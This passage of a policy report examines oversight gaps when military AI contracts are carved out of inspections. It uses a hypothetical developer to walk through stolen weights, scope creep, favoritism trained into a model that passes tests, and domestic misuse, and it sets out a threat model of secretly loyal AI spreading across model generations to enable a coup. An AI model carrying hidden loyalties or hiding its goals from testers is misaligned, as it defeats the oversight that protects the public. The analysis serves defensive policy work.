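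These checks can still cover the model before it becomes part of a classified system. A developer usually trains its main models in ordinary offices, and a flaw that an auditor finds there may also exist in the military version. However, a favorable audit of the commercial product would not show that the military version was equally well protected. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while the monitoring in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

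Government testers can get clearances more easily than private auditors. The executive order on AI cybersecurity of June 2, 2026, provides for voluntary model testing run by the NSA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NSA staff are used to classified work, so secrecy is less of a problem for them. But the agency is less independent because it is part of the Defense Department and might use the models itself. OpenAI has suggested basing federal testing at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's testers would have less stake in the military's programs but would need permission to see them.

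Testing also addresses a narrower question than the one at the center of the Anthropic dispute. A tester can learn whether a model finds tanks in satellite photographs or follows an order to hide its mistakes, but not whether an analyst later uses the model on Americans' location data. To find that out, someone would have to read the usage records, which would be on the classified network.

Congress could give civilian evaluators the access they lack. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate advanced AI through the Commerce Department, none of which is law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch a developer train its ordinary models and notice a safety problem well before a yearly audit would. But without an explicit right to enter special access programs,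 they could not follow the work once an engineer took a copy of the model into a secured room.

Another proposal, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. How far it applies to military work would depend on what counts as a release. Claude Gov, for example, went only to national security customers, so a definition limited to public releases could exclude the models the military uses for its most sensitive work.

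## A worked example: carving out an AI developer's contract

This example applies real rules to a hypothetical company, Wexcombe AI, whose contracts, and the problems with them, are also invented. Wexcombe sells a language model to the public and adapts copies of it for three military services. It does the classified work in its own building, which is the situation where a carve-out matters most.

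The Army uses its copy under an ordinary Secret contract to predict from mechanics' notes which trucks will break down. The Air Force uses its copy under an acknowledged special access program to identify foreign radars from their signals. The Navy uses its copy under an unacknowledged special access program to search foreign phone records for weapons smugglers.

At first DCSA inspects all three contracts. The Air Force and the Navy then carve theirs out.

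| Contract | Who knows about it | Inspections before the carve-out | Inspections after the carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, Secret | The Army, DCSA and the Wexcombe staff who work on it. The public may know it exists. | DCSA, every 12 months on paper | No change |
| Air Force, acknowledged program | The public may know the program exists, but only people with access know the details. DCSA's inspectors need access until the carve-out. | DCSA, every 12 months on paper, and the Air Force, at least every two years | The Air Force alone, at least every two years |
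| Navy, unacknowledged program | Only people with access, who include a few DCSA inspectors until the carve-out. Afterward DCSA may know only that a room is off limits. | DCSA, every 12 months on paper, and the Navy, at least every two years | The Navy alone, at least every two years |

Both services were already inspecting their rooms, because the Department of Defense's 2025 manual exempts no organization that supports a special access program. On paper, the radar room would have had three outside inspections in two years, two by DCSA and one by the Air Force. At DCSA's fiscal year 2025 pace of about one review per facility every 32 months, it would have averaged 1.75 inspections over the same period. After the carve-out, the room gets one, or two if the Air Force comes every year to match the operating manual's schedule. The number of inspections might therefore hardly change, though the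 Air Force now does all of them.

### Stolen model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A Wexcombe engineer copies the radar model's weights onto a portable drive and takes the drive home. If the model has 500 billion weights of one byte each, the file is 500 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

Security inspectors are well placed to find the weaknesses that make this possible. The *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) requires contractors to keep classified information confidential, protect it from tampering and have it available when a contract requires it. The baseline controls for special access computers have the same aims. Inspectors from either DCSA or the Air Force could notice that Wexcombe's computers accept any drive an engineer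 plugs in. They could also notice that one of the company's own drives is missing, but only if someone has kept a list of them. For drives classified Secret rather than Top Secret, the 2025 manual requires a list only if the component's central office asks for one.

Something other than an inspection, such as computer logs or a suspicious colleague, would probably reveal the theft, because inspectors are in the room for only a few days a year. The program security officer (PSO) would then appoint someone to find out how it happened, whether the weights had reached anyone else and how much damage they could do. If Wexcombe reported the theft on March 1, 2027, the first report would be due by March 15 and the final one by April 12. The Air Force could suspend the engineer's access in the meantime and would have until April 30 to decide whether to bar him permanently. The PSO also sets the scope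 of the inquiry, even though the thief may have used a weakness that the PSO overlooked.

Programs must also plan for the loss of any special access capability they test or deploy, including how to recover or destroy it. Such a plan works better for a crashed aircraft than for copied model weights, because the Air Force still has the original weights and can't know how many copies exist.

A careful thief might avoid the radar room and steal the commercial model instead. That model is unclassified and is kept in Wexcombe's ordinary offices, where neither DCSA nor the Air Force checks how well the company protects it. The thief would get everything except what training on the Air Force's data added to the radar version.

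### A model altered outside the approved scope

The Air Force has approval for a program that identifies radars. One of its managers asks Wexcombe to retrain the model so that it also recommends which radars to attack first. The engineers have the required access, and no classified information reaches anyone without it.

DCSA's inspectors would almost certainly miss the change. The contract form gives an unclassified description of the work, such as "signal analysis", which would still fit. Controls against tampering would not help, because authorized engineers made the change. The PSO might not have to approve it either, because retraining a model on the same computers does not necessarily affect the computers' security authorization.

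An Air Force inspector who knows the program is more likely to ask why a radar model is ranking targets, but may still find it hard to tell whether the work is out of scope. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction lets the director of the Pentagon's special access central office approve a change of scope in most programs if a working group of special access officials agrees. Adding a capability does not always count as a change of scope that needs the Deputy Secretary's approval. The manager could sincerely believe that ranking radars is a small extension of identifying them.

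Military lawyers would probably catch the problem later, in the written legal review that examines the model as a weapon before commanders can plan to use it. The component is supposed to start this process at least 18 months before the capability enters service, or earlier if tests have shown that it works. The component can ask for a waiver, and the paragraph on waivers does not mention the legal review, though other rules may require that review.

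### Hidden instructions that favor officials

A Wexcombe executive wants to stay on good terms with three senior officials, so he has the commercial model trained to protect them and their friends. The Navy receives a copy. Its version ranks phone numbers by how likely their owners are to be smugglers, and it gives a very low score to the number of a business partner of one of the officials. The model passes the Navy's tests because none of the test numbers belongs to anyone the officials know.

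If the executive had put his instructions in a text file that the model reads before each task, anyone who opened the file could have seen them. Instructions trained into the model can't be read this way. DCSA's inspectors would check who could open the model's files, but would be very unlikely to test how the model treats a particular person. The Navy's inspectors would do much the same. A Navy analyst who knew the smugglers might wonder why an obvious suspect never appeared on the list.

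Specialists who test models for hidden aims would have a better chance. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends giving such auditors access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. Wexcombe trained the favoritism into its commercial model in an ordinary office, so the auditors could examine much of this material without special access. They would need the Navy's permission to see what happened to the model afterward.

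### An unlawful domestic use

The Navy also runs its smuggling model on its own network. An officer loads Americans' phone records into the model and asks it who attended a protest.

Neither DCSA nor the Navy would find this by inspecting Wexcombe, because the company is not involved. The Navy's inspectors also visit Navy offices, where they would check whether the officer had access and whether the network kept logs, but they would not normally read his questions.

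If the model ran on Wexcombe's computers instead, an engineer fixing an error might see the names. She would be supposed to report the misuse through the Navy's special reporting channel. The Inspector General, the defense committees and intelligence oversight officials could also uncover it, but they would probably need a tip.

### What the carve-out removes

| Case | Would DCSA's inspectors find it? | Would the component's inspectors find it? | Who else might? |
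|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Perhaps, and more likely the weakness than the theft | Perhaps, in the same way | Counterintelligence staff, or a colleague of the thief |
| Altered model | Very unlikely | Possibly, if they ask what the new version is for | Military lawyers, or the official who oversees the program's scope |
| Hidden favoritism | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Auditors with access to the model and its training data |
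| Domestic use | No | Unlikely | Intelligence oversight officials, the Inspector General or a colleague of the officer |

DCSA could realistically help only with the theft, because industrial security inspectors check safeguards and seldom test how a model behaves or what it is for. The Air Force's inspectors can look for the same weaknesses, so the carve-out mainly means losing an observer who works outside the sponsoring component. Such an observer has some value even when the component's inspectors are just as skilled.

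The access list removes far more observers than the carve-out does. Suppose Wexcombe has 1,000 employees, 20 of whom have access to the Navy's program, and two DCSA inspectors would also have access without the carve-out. The access list keeps 980 employees from noticing anything odd, while the carve-out removes the two inspectors. Inspectors are more valuable observers than engineers because neither Wexcombe nor the Navy pays them. But they would visit for only a few days at a time, while the employees are in the building all year.

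Few people can explain an AI model's answers, and classifying the decisions based on them makes those answers even harder to question. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes this combination. To discover the favoritism, an outsider would need access to the Navy's program and a way to tell why the business partner's score was so low. Secrecy can also encourage sloppiness and groupthink, so Just Security does not assume that officials act in bad faith. The Air Force manager who stretched the radar program may have meant no harm.

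If the Secretary of Defense waived the Navy's program, most members of the defense committees would lose access too. The Pentagon would present the program's budget documents only to the committees' staff directors. The waiver would hardly affect the chance of finding stolen weights, because members of Congress rarely inspect how contractors store classified material. But it would matter more than the carve-out for domestic use, because the excluded members could have questioned the program's purpose and tried to cut its budget.

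### The concern about insiders and officials

Forethought, a research group, is worried about a larger risk than favors for a business partner. Its 2025 paper argues that a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems that replaced them might obey.

An army's AI systems could openly take orders from one leader, or be secretly loyal to someone such as the head of the company that built them. Forethought also worries that a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack military systems.

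A secret loyalty could spread from one model to the next. Wexcombe's executive might replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor, and eventually a loyal model would reach the armed forces. Military testers would examine it before use, but by then the company might know much more about hiding a loyalty than the testers knew about finding one.

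Special access programs are more relevant to the worry about exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought expects that heads of state and military leaders may be able to demand it on national security grounds. A special access program would give them a lawful way to keep other people out, because officials approve each person by name, and they could use that approval to exclude political rivals as well as foreign spies.

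One official would find it hard to set up such a program alone. Under the 2024 instruction, a component that wants special access protection for something new has 45 days from the start of the project to submit a plan. The plan must describe the secret in plain language and explain why ordinary classification is not enough. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project ends unless it has a waiver. The Deputy Secretary must approve any program that protects something truly novel. An official trying to hide the work might find it easier to put it inside an existing program, whose limits could be as vague as those of the radar program.

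*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns that superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that existing checks and balances were not designed to handle. It calls for strong oversight, but it wants the work done quickly because of Chinese competition. These aims can conflict because each outside approval or inspection takes time.

This concern is still mostly theoretical. Forethought's scenarios require AI far more capable than the models available when it published the paper in April 2025. Forethought cited experiments in which researchers trained models to hide their goals, but considered such deception basic and easy to discover at the time. Auditors should not assume the same of later models.

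Even if the concern is right, a carve-out adds only a little to the danger. DCSA's inspectors would not have tested the commercial model where the executive hid his instructions, and they do not decide who joins a special access program. They might have noticed that a room once full of engineers now held only computers. The Navy's inspectors could notice that too, but they would report it to the Navy, which is a problem if a Navy official is involved in the plan.

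### The case for keeping outsiders away

Stolen model weights could help a hostile government or a terrorist group, and each extra inspector is another person a spy could bribe. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) calls the American approach to securing advanced AI dangerously inadequate.

Forethought agrees that governments should not share military AI widely. It recommends a middle course in which several trusted groups, such as auditors and officials from different branches of government, can see or oversee dangerous capabilities. The danger of leaks is a good reason not to publish the radar model's weights, but a weaker reason to exclude two DCSA inspectors who already hold clearances.

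Specialist inspectors may also do a better job, as the Pentagon argued in the 1980s. An Air Force radar expert could judge the radar model's answers, while a DCSA inspector may also cover companies that make truck parts. The Air Force could add an AI researcher to the team, but the six core inspection areas don't require one. The component's security director must come from the government's career field for security administration, which doesn't guarantee any knowledge of AI.

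DCSA may not have the expertise either. Its 2020 manual on contractors' computers is about protecting information, and a well-protected model can still produce dishonest answers. This is a reason to train or hire AI specialists, whether at DCSA or in the components, but it does not favor the components unless they have more specialists than DCSA. If DCSA does not understand AI, the components' security staff may not learn much about it in DCSA's courses.

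### Remedies

Some of the remedies below come from published proposals. The others are new suggestions, based on what the Pentagon's present rules would allow.

In a proposal published in 2026, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, called for closing what it calls an "undisclosed-models loophole" in the June 2026 executive order on AI. Developers would have to tell the government about any model at least as capable as their best so far, whatever its stage of development. This could reveal a powerful model that Wexcombe's executive was keeping for himself. It would be less useful if the officials receiving the disclosure were the ones abusing the model, so Forethought also wants developers to inform legislators from all major parties.

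| Remedy | Who could adopt it | What it could catch | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Developers, or the Pentagon through its contracts | Hidden favoritism | Published in 2025 |
| Disclosure of unreleased models | The president | A powerful model that few people know about | Published in 2026 |
| A small cleared DCSA team | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Weak safeguards and lenient inspections | Similar proposals in 1984 and 1985 |
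| Joint inspections led by another component | The Pentagon's central office | Weak safeguards and lenient ratings | Extends a present rule |
| Model-change records as a special inspection item | The Pentagon's central office | Unapproved changes and some tampering | New, but uses a technique published in 2025 |
| Notice to the Inspector General | The Deputy Secretary or Congress | Nothing directly, but it would help the office choose what to examine | New |
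| A list of carved-out AI contracts for the defense committees | The Pentagon or Congress | Missing inspections and questionable purposes | New |

Using a cleared DCSA team would keep an outside observer on the contract. DCSA would not need to create a new office for this, because its Industrial Security Directorate already has a Special Access Programs Office. Each year the director of the Pentagon's central office asks the Deputy Secretary to approve a list of positions whose holders get access to every special access program. The Deputy Secretary could add four DCSA inspector positions to that list, but would also have to change the rule that ends DCSA's role in 2029.

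If the four worked in pairs and each pair inspected a room every two weeks, they could visit about 50 rooms a year. They could compare their findings at Wexcombe with the Navy's latest report to see whether the Navy had been too lenient. Without an AI specialist, they would still miss the hidden favoritism. The main drawback is that four people would know about every program, though the Deputy Secretary could reduce this risk by giving each pair half the programs.

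Joint inspections would need fewer new people. Under the 2024 instruction, components must take part in team inspections according to guidance from the Pentagon's central office. That office could have an Air Force inspector lead some visits to Navy contractors, and vice versa. The existing rule on joint inspections would do little at Wexcombe because the two services use separate rooms, but it would become useful if they shared a room to save money on AI chips. If they keep separate rooms, the Navy would have to give an Air Force inspector access to its program, which it may resist.

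Model-change records are probably the best value. The Pentagon's central office could make them a special emphasis item without a new law or manual. For each new version of a model, Wexcombe would record:

- who asked for the change and who approved it
- what data the engineers used
- what the new version is for
- a digital fingerprint of the weights.

A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Forethought recommends saving copies in several safe places and checking them regularly. If the radar model's fingerprint on September 1 differed from the one from June 1, and Wexcombe had recorded no new version in between, an inspector would know that someone had changed the model.

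An accurate record would also help with the altered radar model. If the central office told inspectors to compare the record with the program's approved scope, an inspector could check whether "ranks radars for attack" fell within it. But the engineers might describe the change as "improved analysis", and the fingerprint would not show that the description was false. Forethought recommends dividing the stages of a model's development among teams, which would make it harder for one person to both alter the model and falsify the record.

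These records would not expose the executive's favoritism, because he had the model trained before the Navy took its first fingerprint, and later fingerprints would match that one for years. Only testing the model or examining its training could uncover the favoritism, so the Pentagon would also need to require an audit of the commercial model before accepting a copy.

Notifying the Inspector General would take little effort. A component could send one notice when it takes over the inspection of an AI contract, and another when a contractor asks to keep working after an unsatisfactory rating. The Inspector General's office could then choose contractors at random for a second inspection, subject to the usual limits on its access. A law would be more durable than a Pentagon directive, which a later Deputy Secretary could cancel.

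The defense committees can already see most special access programs, but they may not know which ones use AI or who inspects the developers. After July 2029, a list of carved-out AI contracts would be the same as a list of all special access AI contracts, so it should also give each model's approved purpose, the office that inspects the contractor, and the date and rating of the last inspection. A committee member could then ask why the Navy had not visited Wexcombe for three years. The Pentagon could list waived programs separately for the few lawmakers and staff who have access to them.

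All of these checks might miss the officer who searched for protesters, and probably only a review of the usage records would find him. Forethought recommends that AI developers review such records along with each user's duties, because misuse may become clear only over many sessions. Wexcombe cannot see the Navy's network, so the reviewer would have to be a government official with access to the program, preferably from outside the Navy. The reviewer would not need to understand how the model works to ask why an officer assigned to weapons smuggling had spent a week searching for protesters.
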